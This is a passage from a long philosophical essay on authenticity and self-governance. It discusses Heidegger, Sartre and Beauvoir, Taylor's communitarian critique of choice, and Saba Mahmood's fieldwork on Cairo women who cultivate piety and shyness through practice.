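Heidegger describes three experiences that can shake someone out of this. In anxiety, the familiar world stops mattering to her and she finds herself alone. In facing death, she sees that all her projects will end, so what counts is how she carries them out. In the call of conscience, she recognises that she is responsible for herself and is falling short of what she could be. She can then return to the same life and live it resolutely. For example, a father may attend a dull meeting at his child's school because that is what parents do, or because he has taken a stand on what kind of parent to be. *The Virtue of Authenticity* (2015) quotes Heidegger as saying that being authentically oneself modifies the They and does not require detachment from it.

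The student's society offers him both of his roles, devoted son and soldier, ready-made. Heidegger gives him no way to rank them and can only ask him to take up one in full awareness that it will shape his whole life.

### Bad faith

Sartre took over much of this. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943) he distinguishes a person's facticity from her transcendence. Her facticity is everything given about her, such as her body, her past and her social position. Her transcendence is her ability to step back from all this and ask whether she wants to go on as she is. The student can't change the fact that his brother is dead, but he decides whether the death is a reason to fight or a reason to spare his mother a second loss.

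Bad faith is a kind of self-deception, and in its most familiar form a person treats herself as pure facticity. Someone who says she is a coward the way she might say she is tall hides from herself that she could behave differently. She can do this while being entirely honest with other people. Inez, in Sartre's play *No Exit*, is brutally frank with everyone else but deceives herself about her ability to choose and act differently.

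Sartre doubts that sincere commitment cures bad faith. He imagines a man who resolves to believe that his friend likes him, and who wants this belief to be as solid as a fact about himself. But the man knows that he decided to believe it, and he can reverse that decision. If he tells himself that the matter is closed, he deceives himself again. The student would do the same if he stayed at home and came to think of himself as simply a devoted son, with nothing further to decide. It seems, then, that nobody can be anything definite without bad faith, and if so nobody has a self to be true to. Sartre saw the difficulty and wrote in a footnote that a "self-recovery" was possible. He called it authenticity, but said that this was not the place to describe it.

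The usual solution, which the philosopher Linda Bell worked out, is to reject the assumption that there must be a plain fact about whether a person is devoted. The student can then truthfully say both that he is devoted to his mother, since his devotion shapes what he does, and that he could withdraw it, since nothing guarantees that it will last. Being authentic means knowing and accepting both. Sartre later described authenticity similarly in *Anti-Semite and Jew*, as seeing one's situation clearly and accepting its responsibilities and risks.

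This makes authenticity possible again, but it now depends on how someone holds a commitment, and people can hold vile commitments lucidly. Iftode asks whether a suicide bomber is authentic or brainwashed. Iftode quotes the philosopher Charles Guignon, who thinks our hesitation over the answer shows that what a person is committed to matters as well as how fervently.

Simone de Beauvoir proposed a condition of this kind in *The Ethics of Ambiguity* (1947). She argued that anyone who wills her own freedom must also will everyone else's, because freedom needs an open future and extends itself through the freedom of others. Sartre had sketched the same idea in his lecture. He argued that once a person sees that his values depend on him, he can consistently aim only at freedom, and that he can't aim at his own freedom without aiming at other people's too.

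This would count against the student if he followed his father into collaboration, but it doesn't help him choose between his mother and the Free French. Sartre accepts this. He compares Maggie Tulliver in George Eliot's *The Mill on the Floss*, who gives up the man she loves because he is engaged to someone else, with a heroine of Stendhal's who would have taken him. He considers their moralities opposite but equivalent, because both aim at freedom. The argument for the condition is also incomplete. Beauvoir gives a person a good reason to care about the freedom of those who will carry her projects forward, but it isn't obvious that they include everybody.

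### Objections to both views

Critics of self-discovery mostly deny that there is anything to discover. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, Bialystok argued in 2014 that the ideal of authenticity requires a true self with an essential structure, and that current accounts have not solved the metaphysical problems this creates. Feldman, whose doubts about the smoker's "real" wishes came up earlier, argued the same year for giving up the ideal altogether. He thinks it rests on confusions about the self, how far gut feelings reveal a person's values, and the supposedly corrupting influence of society. Richard Rorty called it a myth that people come to know a truth that was inside them all along. Michel Foucault also rejected the hidden self and recommended that people make their lives into works of art, without fixed rules.

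Bialystok's objection is strongest against a self that is complete from the beginning and never changes, but few people need to believe in such a self. *The Virtue of Authenticity* allows that a person may have some natural core, but holds that she can change it deeply as she matures and may be authentic in giving up traits she no longer identifies with. For self-discovery, the student needs only attachments that he had before he started deliberating, and he plainly had those. Rorty and Foucault risk giving up more than the hidden self, because if people remake themselves from one moment to the next, "authentic" can only refer to whatever feels right at the time.

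Charles Taylor makes the main objection to self-creation in "Responsibility for Self" (1976), using Sartre's own example. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* records that he later revised the essay under the title "What Is Human Agency?" Middelkoop's *A Phenomenological Defence of Radical Re-evaluation* (2020) quotes the central passage of the 1976 version. Taylor agrees that the dilemma is cruel, but argues that it is a dilemma only because the student's choice does not create the claims on him. If it did, he could end his distress at any moment by declaring one of them "dead and inoperative". He could decide that his mother's despair didn't matter and leave for England without distress.

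This argument relies on a distinction between weighing desires and evaluating them. Someone choosing between two holidays can ask which would satisfy more of what she wants. The student has to ask which of his desires is worthier, and he needs words like "noble" and "just" to do it. Taylor calls this strong evaluation, and he thinks a person who does it recognises values rather than creating them by choosing.

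For Sartre this is self-deception, because a man who says that his values impose themselves on him is ignoring that he wills them himself. Sartre can also explain the dilemma without binding values. *Rethinking Existentialism* (Webber, 2023) sets out Sartre's early theory, on which people find reasons in the world because of projects they already have. A "keep off the grass" sign is a reason to keep off for someone who dislikes conflict, and a reason to walk on it for someone who enjoys defying authority. These projects form a network, so giving up one disturbs many others. Sartre wrote that a person could always have acted otherwise, "But at what price?" On this account the mother has a claim because being a good son is already one of the student's projects, and he can't drop it without changing much else about himself.

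This explains why the student would lose something by ignoring his mother, but he also thinks it would be wrong, and Taylor explains that better. Taylor's argument shows that both claims bind the student before he chooses, but not which should win. Since they conflict, he still has to put one first. A moderate follower of Sartre could concede that the student finds the two claims but maintain that he makes himself a certain kind of person by ranking them. Taylor's account of the hardest questions is fairly close to this. In his view, someone who questions her most basic evaluations has no definite yardstick, only an unstructured sense of what matters, which she tries to put into words.

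### Finding and making at once

Iftode thinks that philosophers draw the line between discovery and creation too sharply, in Kierkegaard's case and in others. The Romantics told people to be true to their own nature, but they also thought that a person gives this nature a definite shape by expressing it, as a poet does. On the creation side, Sartre required that all of a person's free acts fit into one original choice that runs through her life. Bunch (2019), in *Authenticity and Enhancement*, arranges recent accounts on a scale from pure creation to pure discovery and argues that both extremes fail. She finds mostly creation-based accounts the most plausible, though incomplete, and ends by defining authenticity as living according to one's values.

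Somogy Varga offers the most developed middle position in *Authenticity as an Ethical Ideal* (2012). He rejects both the "inner sense" model, on which a person identifies her defining features by introspection, and the "productionist" model, on which she makes herself as an artist makes a work. He examines choices that define a life, many of which he calls "alternativeless" because the person feels she must take one option even though she has others. Before she chooses, she has only vague intuitions about what matters to her. Choosing gives them a shape, so she both finds out who she is and helps to determine it. Her commitment also binds her to more than she happens to care about. If the student stays with his mother out of devotion, he has accepted a value that other people understand too, and they can tell him that reading the newspaper all day while she weeps is not devotion.

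Sartre would distrust the feeling of necessity, since "I could do no other" is just what people say in bad faith. Varga can answer that the person knows she is able to do otherwise but could not do so and remain who she is, which is close to Sartre's own remark about the price. A more serious problem is that many hard choices don't feel this way. The student is torn because he sees two live alternatives. Guignon, who reviewed the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that Varga's only example is Martin Luther, and that ordinary people have many commitments that clash. A woman may be a professor, a mother, a carer for her parents and an aspiring violinist, and she muddles through. Varga's account seems right about some people at some moments. The student might come to feel such a necessity after a week of thinking, but nothing guarantees that he will.

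In 2017 Rings proposed that a person's commitments are authentic only if she chooses them while acknowledging the facts about her own history and present situation, however the choice feels. This would rule out the choice of a student who left for England telling himself that his mother would be fine, or who stayed without admitting that the journey frightened him. Sartre's real student meets the condition easily, since he knew what his leaving would do to his mother and how little he might achieve by it. So the condition excludes some ways of choosing but doesn't determine whether he should stay or leave. It also shouldn't require full self-knowledge, because few people know their own motives well and authentic commitments would then be very rare.

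### A preference one day old

Suppose the student decides one evening to leave for England, and the next morning an uncle tries to talk him out of it. Whether the uncle thinks a true self is found or made, it would be wrong to lock the student in, because the student's right to decide depends on his having made up his own mind, not on how long ago he did so. The two views differ on whether the new decision already expresses his true self, and so on whether the uncle has grounds for telling him, "This isn't really you."

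If the self is found, the resolution has as much authority as the attachment behind it. That may be a great deal if the student has finally understood what his brother's death means to him, or hardly any if he had spent the evening listening to stirring speeches. The uncle may be right to doubt the resolution, though he could be mistaken about who his nephew really is, and psychologists have run experiments on how people make such judgements. A new preference can also have full authority at once, for Varga if it puts into words what the student already half knew, and for Rings if he faced the facts when he formed it. Taylor would want the student to be able to say what makes going worthwhile, beyond the fact that he has chosen it.

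On Sartre's early theory, the resolution has as much authority as any preference could have, because it doesn't have to match anything older, but it keeps that authority only as long as the student goes on endorsing it. Webber explains that for the early Sartre projects have no inertia, so a preference for staying, formed at breakfast, would have just as good a claim. Webber thinks this leaves it a mystery what commitment is. In an earlier book, *The Existentialism of Jean-Paul Sartre*, he had read Sartre as holding that a change in someone's most basic project has no motive and happens by chance. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that Sartre believed in free choice, not chance. This matters because if the student's resolution came about by chance, it is hard to see why it should represent him more than a coin toss would.

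Beauvoir thought that projects gain inertia as people keep pursuing them, a process Webber calls sedimentation. His example is Chantal, a young teacher in one of Beauvoir's early stories, who rejects her strict Catholic upbringing and wants to help her students lead liberated lives. But she is annoyed when one student treats her as an equal, and disgusted when another asks for badly needed help of a kind her upbringing condemned. She sincerely prefers her new values, but she hasn't yet lived by them long enough to wear away the old ones. According to Webber, Sartre had come to share Beauvoir's view by the end of the 1940s.

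This is the most plausible account of a preference someone has only just formed. The student's resolution is his because he arrived at it and endorses it, but it is not yet an established part of him. If he longs for home during his first week in a Spanish camp, that doesn't prove he chose falsely, and a friend who reminded him why he left would be helping him become what he decided to be.

Beauvoir's account also gives a reason not to treat a more settled preference as having more authority. In *The Second Sex* she describes how adults encourage girls to be pleasing and discourage them from climbing trees. Girls form aims of their own, but they tend to keep the ones that the people around them make easy, and after twenty years people call those aims a woman's character. Her wish to please may then be much firmer than a wish for independence that she formed last month. Its firmness is evidence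 of how long she has practised it and how much help she had, but it doesn't show that she governs herself when she acts on it.

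## Deciding that warm mud matters most: the communitarian objection

Sartre's student had to choose between his mother and his country, and it is obvious why both matter. In *The Ethics of Authenticity*, Charles Taylor (1991) considers instead the claim that the most significant thing a person can do is wiggle his toes in warm mud. Taylor says that he couldn't simply decide this was so, and that he wouldn't know what to make of someone who claimed to feel it.

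Taylor uses the example in a defence of authenticity. Critics such as the American philosopher Allan Bloom saw mostly selfishness in young people's talk of self-fulfilment. Taylor agrees that much of this talk is shallow, but thinks it falls short of the ideal behind it. He tries to show people who already want to be true to themselves what this commits them to, rather than to convince people who accept no moral demands at all.

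### Why choosing is not enough

The argument has four steps.

1. Being authentic means living by what is original in oneself, and only differences that matter can define a person. A woman may be the only person alive with exactly 3,732 hairs on her head, but that tells nobody who she is. She might define herself by playing Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata like no one else.
2. People can make sense of the claim that something matters only against a background of standards that they did not choose. Taylor calls this background a horizon. If 3,732 were a sacred number in the woman's society, her hair could matter.
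3. So a person cannot make something significant just by choosing it or by feeling strongly about it.
4. An ideal of authenticity that rejects every standard from outside the self therefore defeats itself, because it removes whatever could make being oneself worthwhile.

Someone who believes in choice can reply that choosing itself makes a life significant. Taylor answers that this belief also depends on a horizon. Anyone who holds it thinks that shaping one's own life is noble and going along with the crowd is feeble, and that this is true whether or not he decides it is. Choosing is also not enough by itself to make a life significant. Nobody becomes the author of his own life by ordering steak and fries for lunch instead of poutine, so some choices must already be more important than others.

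Taylor applies this to the defence of gay relationships. Some people argue that these relationships are as worthy as heterosexual ones because any freely chosen option is as worthy as any other. That puts sexual orientation on a level with a preference for tall or blond partners, which nobody criticises because it doesn't matter. The argument was supposed to show that gay relationships have equal worth, but it makes them trivial. Taylor thinks that a real defence has to look at what gay and heterosexual lives are like.

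He admits that his conclusion is modest. He claims only that something such as history, nature, the needs of other people, citizenship or God must matter for a person to have an identity that isn't trivial. A man who spent his life recording the history of one small town would have such an identity.

The second step also leaves open the possibility that significance comes from shared human attitudes, since the number is sacred only because a whole society treats it as sacred. Taylor wants a stronger conclusion, because he thinks people discover that some things are worthwhile. But his objection to the believer in choice needs only the weaker claim that one person can't make mud significant on his own.

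### Self-determining freedom

Taylor thinks that people overrate choice because they have confused authenticity with another ideal, which he calls self-determining freedom. According to this ideal, I am free only when I decide for myself alone what concerns me and break the hold of every outside influence. This demands more than freedom from interference, because a woman could do whatever she wanted even though her society had shaped all her wants. Taylor finds an influential early statement of the ideal in Rousseau, who also gave it a political form in the idea that citizens are free when they obey a general will that is their own. Kant later turned it into a purely moral idea, autonomy.

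Authenticity grew up alongside the ideal of self-determining freedom, sometimes in the same books, and both oppose conformity. But self-determining freedom, taken to its limit, leaves nothing that a person has to respect when she chooses, so Taylor concludes that authenticity "can't, shouldn't, go all the way" with it. He also describes a vicious circle. As religious and social standards lose their hold, choice comes to seem like the only thing that can still give life a point, and relying on choice weakens those standards further.

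Taylor separates the ideals by distinguishing the manner of a commitment from its matter. Authenticity requires that a commitment be mine in manner, meaning that I hold it as my own and not because people like me usually do. The matter of the commitment can be something other than me. A nurse who stays on the ward to help her patients get better has an aim that is entirely her own, though it concerns them. Taylor thinks people find real fulfilment only in things that have significance apart from their own desires.

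### Caring about cracks in the pavement

Harry Frankfurt's essay *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982) offers a reply to the claim that feeling can't create significance. Frankfurt imagines someone who cares a great deal about not stepping on the cracks in the pavement. He argues that the person has made this important to himself by caring about it, and that his mistake is to have done so for something that isn't worth caring about.

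If a man plans his week around warm mud and is miserable when the ground freezes, then mud is important to him, whatever anyone thinks of it. But Taylor is right that the man's feeling doesn't make mud worth this devotion. If he says mud matters because it is the element of the world spirit, other people can ask whether there is a world spirit, and he could turn out to be wrong.

Being authentic, in the sense of expressing who one is, seems to require only acting on what is important to oneself. If warm mud matters more deeply to this man than anything else, he expresses himself when he steps into it barefoot. Taylor's argument therefore shows that the man's authenticity isn't worth much, not that he is inauthentic. That is a serious problem for anyone who offers authenticity as an ideal to live by.

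Caring may also play a larger part when the options are all worthwhile. *A Defense of 'Strong Voluntarism'* (Cohen 1998) quotes with approval the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who says that when we choose one thing over another, or come to care about it more, we settle what was unsettled before. A nurse who could have worked equally well with children or with the dying may find after ten years in a hospice that the work has become hers, although no standard had favoured it over working with children.

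### A life that sets its own standard

Taylor's argument may suggest that standards come first and an original person has to satisfy them. Alessandro Ferrara gives a different account in *Reflective Authenticity* (1998), using Kant's theory of beauty. Kant held that no rule can prove a painting beautiful, yet a person who finds it beautiful expects others to agree. Great original works also become examples that later artists learn from. Ferrara thinks a person's life can be exemplary in this way. What she does may fit who she is so well that others recognise the fit and learn from it, even though no general principle required her to live that way.

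Florence Nightingale is a good example of what he has in mind. Her wealthy family opposed her wish to work as a nurse, an occupation that people of their class thought disreputable in the 1840s. Within a generation nursing had become a respectable calling for an educated woman, and her life was a large part of the reason. Anyone who had judged her plans by the standards of her class at the time would have misjudged them.

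But Nightingale believed that God had called her to his service, and caring for the sick was an old Christian duty. She changed one part of her society's horizon by relying on another. Taylor can accept this, since he compares finding oneself to being an artist who has to invent a new way of painting or writing before she knows what she has to express. So Ferrara corrects the view that standards are fixed without bringing back the idea that choice is enough. Whether a life is exemplary depends on what other people can see in it, so the man in the mud can't make his life exemplary by declaring that it is.

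Ferrara's account has its own difficulty, because a swindler's life may also fit him perfectly. Other people can recognise the fit and learn from it how to swindle. To explain why they shouldn't follow him, Ferrara has to appeal to something besides the fit between a person and his life.

### Identity and other people

Taylor has another argument that a person can't achieve authenticity alone. To define themselves, people need languages, by which he means words but also gestures, art and ways of showing love, and they learn these from people who matter to them. As adults they still define themselves in conversation with what parents, friends and lovers want to see in them, and sometimes in a fight against it. The conversation with one's parents continues after they die. Even a hermit is talking to God, and a solitary artist is addressing an audience that may not exist yet.

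Some good things can also be enjoyed only with other people. If a man enjoys what he values most only with the woman he loves, Taylor says, she becomes part of his identity. Taylor infers that it is self-defeating to treat relationships as means to one's own fulfilment, to be dropped when they stop working. In his view, someone who plans on a series of temporary partners is exploring ways of enjoying herself, not finding out who she is. This goes too far, because people often learn a lot about themselves from relationships that they knew would end, such as a friendship during a year abroad. But Taylor is right that a person can hardly be formed by someone she regards throughout as a convenience.

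Mortimer (2025), in *Becoming authentic*, thinks that Taylor doesn't go far enough, because he says only that other people shape the self and not that they are literally parts of it. Mortimer's example is Hana, a young woman whose parents and community have always controlled her, and who feels that her deepest values were foisted on her. If she uses those values to decide what to become, her upbringing still determines the result. If she sets them aside, she has nothing of her own to decide with. Drawing on the Japanese philosopher Yasuo Deguchi, Mortimer offers two solutions. Hana's values may be hers after all, because her self includes the people who raised her. Or she can think through her options with friends she trusts, and the decision will express a self that includes those friends.

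It is hard to accept that Hana's values might be her own because the people who controlled her are part of her. If that were so, every successful domination would be a form of self-expression. Taylor's weaker claim helps her more, because it allows her to define herself by struggling against her parents.

### Inherited roles and unchosen aims

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism* groups Taylor with Alasdair MacIntyre, Michael Sandel and Michael Walzer. All four criticised John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which the state's main task is to fairly secure the liberties and resources people need to live as they choose. None of them called himself a communitarian. The label came mostly from their critics, who used it for the view that communities largely shape who people are and that morality and politics should take account of this.

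MacIntyre argues in *After Virtue* (1981) that a human life makes sense only as a story, and that people enter theirs in the middle. A woman is already somebody's daughter and a citizen of some town, and she has to know which stories she belongs to before she can know what to do. He thinks modern Americans who say that slavery has nothing to do with them because they never owned a slave have misunderstood who they are. Taylor claims only that some standards must come from outside the self, whereas MacIntyre thinks that each person starts life with particular debts and duties. Andrew Jason Cohen objects that a story about a self can't be the self, since one can always ask whom the story is about. That is true, but MacIntyre could reply that without the story nobody would understand what a person does or owes.

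Sandel rejects the idea that a person exists first and acquires aims afterwards. He thinks that Rawls needs a self that always stands "at a certain distance from the interests it has", and that real people aren't like this because they find themselves in families and nations, and some of these ties partly define them. For someone like that, the main question is who she is, and she answers it by discovering aims that she shares with others. This is a version of the self-discovery view in which what she finds was never hers alone. Sandel would say that the student could not choose whether to be his mother's son.

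The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka gave the best-known liberal reply. He argues that liberals need only claim that no particular aim is "exempt from possible re-examination", which doesn't require a self without aims. A person reconsidering her religion relies on her loyalty to her friends and her respect for evidence, and on another occasion she can reconsider that loyalty. She can question any of her attachments, but not all of them at once, because she always compares one version of herself, with its attachments, against another.

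Kymlicka also shares Taylor's low opinion of choice for its own sake. Kymlicka (1988), in *Liberalism and Communitarianism*, points out that someone who has chosen twenty marriage partners isn't leading a better life than someone who has never had reason to revise their first choice. And someone writes a book because she has something to say, not in order to be free. Her freedom matters because it allows her to say it.

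Cohen thinks that Kymlicka should go further. If a person can step back from each of her aims, then she is the thing that chooses, not any of her aims or all of them together. Her aims show only how she is, not what she is. Someone else's influence may limit her options but never settles which of them she takes. Cohen adds that this makes ties to family and friends deeper, since keeping a tie she could give up shows that she values it.

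The inference is weak. Every plank of a ship can be replaced, but it doesn't follow that the ship is something over and above its planks. And even if Cohen is right, his view protects self-governance by leaving authenticity with no content, because a bare chooser has no loves or convictions to be true to.

To show that Kymlicka's claim is too sweeping, Sandel's defenders need only one attachment that a person can't revise without falling apart. A child's love for her mother is a plausible candidate. Such an attachment would limit what a person can revise, but she can govern her own life even if she can't stop loving her mother.

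### Standards that do harm

Kymlicka insists on re-examination because people often inherit bad standards. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives the example of an oppressed woman, who has a basic interest in being able to question what her tradition tells her about being a good wife and mother. If her sense of what matters has to come from a horizon she didn't choose, the question may seem settled in favor of the men who benefit from that horizon before she can ask it.

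Taylor can answer that a horizon tells people which questions are important without fixing the answers. Unlike someone choosing between steak and poutine, the woman who rebels thinks that her husband treats her unjustly, and she didn't invent justice. Taylor also notes that a society which holds up a demeaning picture of some group can damage its members if they come to believe it.

This answer works only if the society contains something better to appeal to. In *Authenticity of Cultures and of Persons* (2013), the philosopher Beate Roessler gives a reason to expect that it usually will. She criticises the German notion of a *Leitkultur*, a guiding culture that some politicians want immigrants to adopt, and argues that no culture has a uniform core. Cultures overlap and change, and at best people learn from them how to distance themselves from what they have learned. Huck learned in Missouri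 to feel bound by gratitude, as well as to see Jim as property.

MacIntyre is more open to the charge, because he thinks people inherit duties as well as questions. He says that rebelling against an inherited identity is one way of expressing it. But the *Stanford Encyclopedia* is right that a community where people simply accept the roles they are given is a poor model for a large modern society, whose members disagree about those roles.

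Many people never rebel against the values they were raised with. Roessler discusses Robert Noggle's example of Oppressed Olivia, who was brought up to believe that women are naturally subservient and whose deepest wish is to be a housewife. Roessler concludes that Olivia is autonomous, though imperfectly, even if her values aren't fully her own. Otherwise hardly anyone would count as autonomous, since consumer society distorts people's wishes too. That seems right about how others should treat her. But her wish can be deep, and make sense to all her neighbours, and still be partly the result of an injustice. So a shared horizon doesn't guarantee a preference's authority any more than choice does.

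### Adorno on the word itself

Theodor Adorno was a German Marxist, not a communitarian, but his book *The Jargon of Authenticity* (1964) is often mentioned alongside these arguments. In it he attacked Heidegger and the many West German teachers, clergymen and officials who had taken to using solemn words such as "commitment" and "encounter". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that this "liturgy of inwardness" assumed an individual who sees through herself and can choose herself, when people form themselves largely by imitating others.

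He also considered the jargon an ideology, meaning a way of talking that hides who has power and who benefits. It turns what is often a question of money into a question of inner attitude. A hospital might praise its nurses for their vocation and pay them badly. The nurse's friends may be right that management isn't really her, but the hospital also saves money if its nurses believe their true selves belong at the bedside.

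Adorno would be just as suspicious of horizons and inherited roles, since those also tend to serve someone's interests. But a belief can serve an employer and still be true, and the nurse did care about her patients for fifteen years. Adorno gives her a good reason to ask who taught her to think of the work as her calling.

### What the man in the mud can ask for

Taylor's argument counts most strongly against fusing autonomy and authenticity, so that an aim is mine, and matters, simply because I chose it. It also rules out making a self from nothing. It does not reject authenticity, which Taylor explicitly says still involves creation, originality and often opposition to society's rules. He criticises Jacques Derrida and Michel Foucault for emphasising these features and forgetting the horizons and the conversation with others.

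Autonomy also survives the objection, because governing oneself doesn't require inventing one's own standards. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, describes how John Christman worked the communitarian criticisms into a liberal theory. For Christman, a competent person is autonomous with respect to a basic value if she wouldn't feel alienated from it after reflecting, without distortion, on how she came to have it. She is alienated from a value if she feels that it can't be part of an acceptable story of her life. She may have inherited the value from her grandmother, and she can use MacIntyre's story to test it. Quante objects that Christman leaves it unclear how much alienation is too much, but on any reading a person can be autonomous without having chosen the value.

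Taylor says that a person's feelings are never sufficient grounds for respecting his position. This is true if respecting a position means thinking that it has some merit. But Darwall's example of the grown daughter and her broccoli showed that the right to be left alone doesn't depend on having a good explanation, so the man's friends may not drag him out of the puddle. If he asks them to help him give up his job for the mud, they can fairly ask him why, and "because I chose it" is not a good enough answer. If he tells them that the puddle is the only place where he has felt calm since his son died, they have a reason to help.

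## Pious women in Cairo who train themselves to feel shy

Taylor's man in the mud has a strong feeling but no standard to justify it. Amal, who lived in Cairo in the 1990s, accepted a standard that required her to be shy, but she didn't feel shy at all.

Saba Mahmood's *Politics of Piety* (2005) describes women in a religious movement that had spread to nearly every neighbourhood of Cairo. Mahmood, an anthropologist, did fieldwork from 1995 to 1997 in five mosques, some attended by richer women and some by poorer ones. The women taught one another scripture and the conduct it called for, including how to dress and speak. Egyptian women had never before held lessons in mosques in such numbers, and a popular teacher could draw five hundred. Yet they taught submission to God, which in many matters meant accepting the authority of men. Mahmood had grown up on the feminist left in Pakistan, where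 she and her friends attributed such movements to poor education or Saudi influence, but she had come to find those explanations inadequate.

Amal belonged to a group of four working women in their thirties who read the Quran together. None of them came from a devout family, and some had fought their relatives to live as they did. Mahmood found Amal outspoken and confident. One day the group discussed a verse in which a young woman walks shyly towards Moses. Amal said she used to think that acting shyly would be hypocritical because she did not feel shy. The verse made her realise that shyness was one of the good deeds. Since she naturally lacked it, she had to create it first, and she found that eventually "your inside learns" to have it too.

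Her friend Nama said that the veil worked the same way. At first a woman is embarrassed to wear it, because people tell her that she looks older and will never find a husband. She wears it because God commands it, and in time she feels uncomfortable without it.

The Arabic word they used, *al-haya*, covers modesty and reserve as well as shyness. Amal went on speaking her mind, but with the restraint she thought God required of a pious woman.

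### Practice before feeling

Amal took her lack of shyness as a sign that her training was incomplete, so she acted shy before she felt any inclination to, for example by lowering her voice or her eyes. People often assume that a sincere act expresses a feeling that is already there, but Amal repeated such acts to train her memory and desires until her feelings matched her conduct. Unlike a dieter who might stop dieting on reaching a certain weight, she could not then give up the conduct. Mahmood compares the veil to healthy eating, which is both a way of becoming healthy and part of living healthily.

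The training extended beyond religious acts. A young woman asked Mona, an experienced member of the movement, why she could not get up for the dawn prayer. Mona asked what she looked at during the day, whether she insulted people when she was angry, and whether it hurt her to see somebody sin. The young woman said she quarrelled with her sister most days. Mona told her to think of God and keep quiet when her sister started a fight, and to learn to miss the prayer as she would miss a meal. Mahmood concludes that the women saw the desire to pray as a result of right conduct, whereas most people would call it the cause.

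Some of the women also learned to weep while praying, by imagining that God was holding them in his hands or that they were crossing the bridge, narrow as a blade, over the fires of hell. But they thought it wrong to weep in order to impress other worshippers. So they distinguished sincerity from pretence by the purpose of an act, not by whether the feeling came first. This is reasonable. A man who dislikes his neighbour is pretending if he acts friendly in order to borrow the neighbour's car, but not if he does so to get over his dislike.

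The idea that people can acquire a virtue by practicing it is old in both Europe and Egypt. Aristotle held that people become brave by doing brave things. The theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, adapted Aristotle's account of virtue for Muslims, and the women's instruction booklets still drew on al-Ghazali's exercises.

Mahmood's fieldwork is better evidence of what the women aimed at than of how often they succeeded. She calls Amal's group "virtuosos of piety" and says she is more interested in the movement's ideals than in whether particular people lived up to them. Women who practised shyness for years and felt no different might have given her a different account.

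### A desire neither found nor invented

On the self-discovery view, Amal seems to have betrayed herself, because she looked inward, found confidence, and then set about changing it to suit a rule. A defender of the view can reply that her deepest attachment was to God and that her shyness expressed it, much as a shy man who loves his daughter might learn to dance for her wedding. This reply is partly convincing, but the women told Mahmood that they had also struggled with themselves to want a stricter religious life, and Mona thought that even the desire to pray had to be cultivated. If devotion comes partly from practice, Amal may have found little more in herself at the start than a wish to be devout, and a wish to be different gives a person very little to be true to.

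The self-creation view looks more promising, because Amal made herself shy through her own actions. Beauvoir's account of how a person's projects become a settled character describes her progress well. But Sartre's version requires a person to recognise that her values depend on her, and Amal thought the value of shyness came from God. Sartre would answer that she chose to read the verse as a command to her, just as the Jesuit chose to read his failures as a sign. He would have a point, since other Egyptians read the same scripture differently. Still, Amal was trying to make shyness stop feeling like a choice, and what she would count as success in this Sartre would call bad faith.

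Frankfurt's account fits Amal better than either view of where the self comes from, although he mainly considered people who take sides among desires they already have. Amal endorsed a desire she didn't yet have, then trained herself to feel it. If reflective endorsement gives a desire its authority, her shyness has more authority than her old boldness.

### Egyptians who disagreed

Mahmood often contrasts the mosque women with liberal ideas about the self, but some of the women's sharpest critics were Egyptian Muslims. Amna, a medical student in her twenties, recited the Quran with a group at a Cairo social club. Several women in that group had tried the mosque lessons and given them up. Amna found the sobbing at Friday prayers offensive. She didn't deny that some worshippers loved God, but she thought many wept to earn merit, or because Abu Bakr, the first caliph, was known for weeping.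 She said people should weep only when they feel so strongly that they can't stop themselves.

Amna did not object to learning from Abu Bakr. According to Mahmood, she thought a worshipper should reflect on his example until she finds something in herself that responds to it, which is close to what Charles Taylor means by resonance. The mosque women, by contrast, thought that copying him was how a person developed the capacity to respond.

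Muhammad Said Ashmawi, an Egyptian judge, made a similar objection to the veil in 1994, in a published dispute with the country's mufti, its senior authority on religious law. Ashmawi considered modesty an inner quality of any decent person, and the veil a regional custom older than Islam. He wanted to keep the virtue and drop the requirement to wear the veil, but Amal and Nama believed they had acquired the virtue partly by wearing it.

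Amna was right that imitation can produce people who are merely good at weeping. But Mona had a way to spot them, because she judged the young woman's prayers partly by how the young woman treated her sister at home. Amna's complaint is strongest against worshippers who weep but don't otherwise change.

In *Creating Conservatism or Emancipating Subjects?* (2011), the Cairo anthropologist Hania Sholkamy warns that using religion to remedy injustice against women carries many risks. She wants to separate religion as politics, as morality and as personal piety, and uses women's hair as her example. The distinction matters for Nama, whose veil may be an exercise in modesty for her and still add to the pressure on a neighbor who would prefer not to wear one.

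### Whether the women govern themselves

Amal appears to satisfy Dworkin's formula of authenticity plus procedural independence. She identifies with her wish to be shy, she reached it by thinking about a text, and there is no sign that anyone deceived her. People who heard Mahmood's findings often told her that the women were model autonomous agents who pursued their own desire for piety against social obstacles. Mahmood disagrees. She thinks this judgement depends on separating what a person truly wants from what society prescribes, which no one can do for a woman who came to want something by doing what was prescribed. She makes the same criticism of Taylor, who accepts that people become who they are through their relationships with others but still expects a person to look at herself clearly and sort out which aims are her own.

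This is unfair to some procedural theories. Christman's test allows for values that a person got from her society, and Amal would probably pass it. The difficulty is that her training was designed to remove the feeling of alienation that the test checks for. Nama felt alienated from the veil when she first put it on, and later she felt alienated without it. She might have failed Christman's test the first time and passed it the second. Anyone who applies the test only after the training will approve of every training that works, including training that nobody ought to undergo. So how a woman entered the training, and whether she could have left it halfway, matter more than whether she feels alienated afterwards.

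In *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy*, the philosopher Ranjoo Seodu Herr applies two feminist theories in which self-government depends partly on relations with others. Marina Oshana's theory requires a person to have real control over her life and not be disposed to put obstacles in her own way. Herr thinks Oshana would judge that the mosque women lack autonomy. Andrea Westlund's less demanding theory requires only a readiness to answer for one's commitments when someone with a proper interest in them raises a challenge. Herr argues that the women do not meet even this requirement, because they would answer every challenge to their obedience by referring to God and they try to make obedience automatic.

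Herr's second verdict seems too harsh. By her own account, students aged fifteen to twenty-two at one mosque argued hard with their teachers about the rules on men and women mixing. Mahmood also warns against thinking that the women stopped paying attention once a virtue had become a habit, since they kept checking whether they were acting with the right intention. When Mahmood asked a retired airline administrator why she valued the fear of God, the woman gave a reason that a listener could dispute: some fear paralyses people, but this fear makes them seek forgiveness and behave better. The women may have had no further reason for obeying God, but a secular person asked why suffering matters may soon run out of reasons too.

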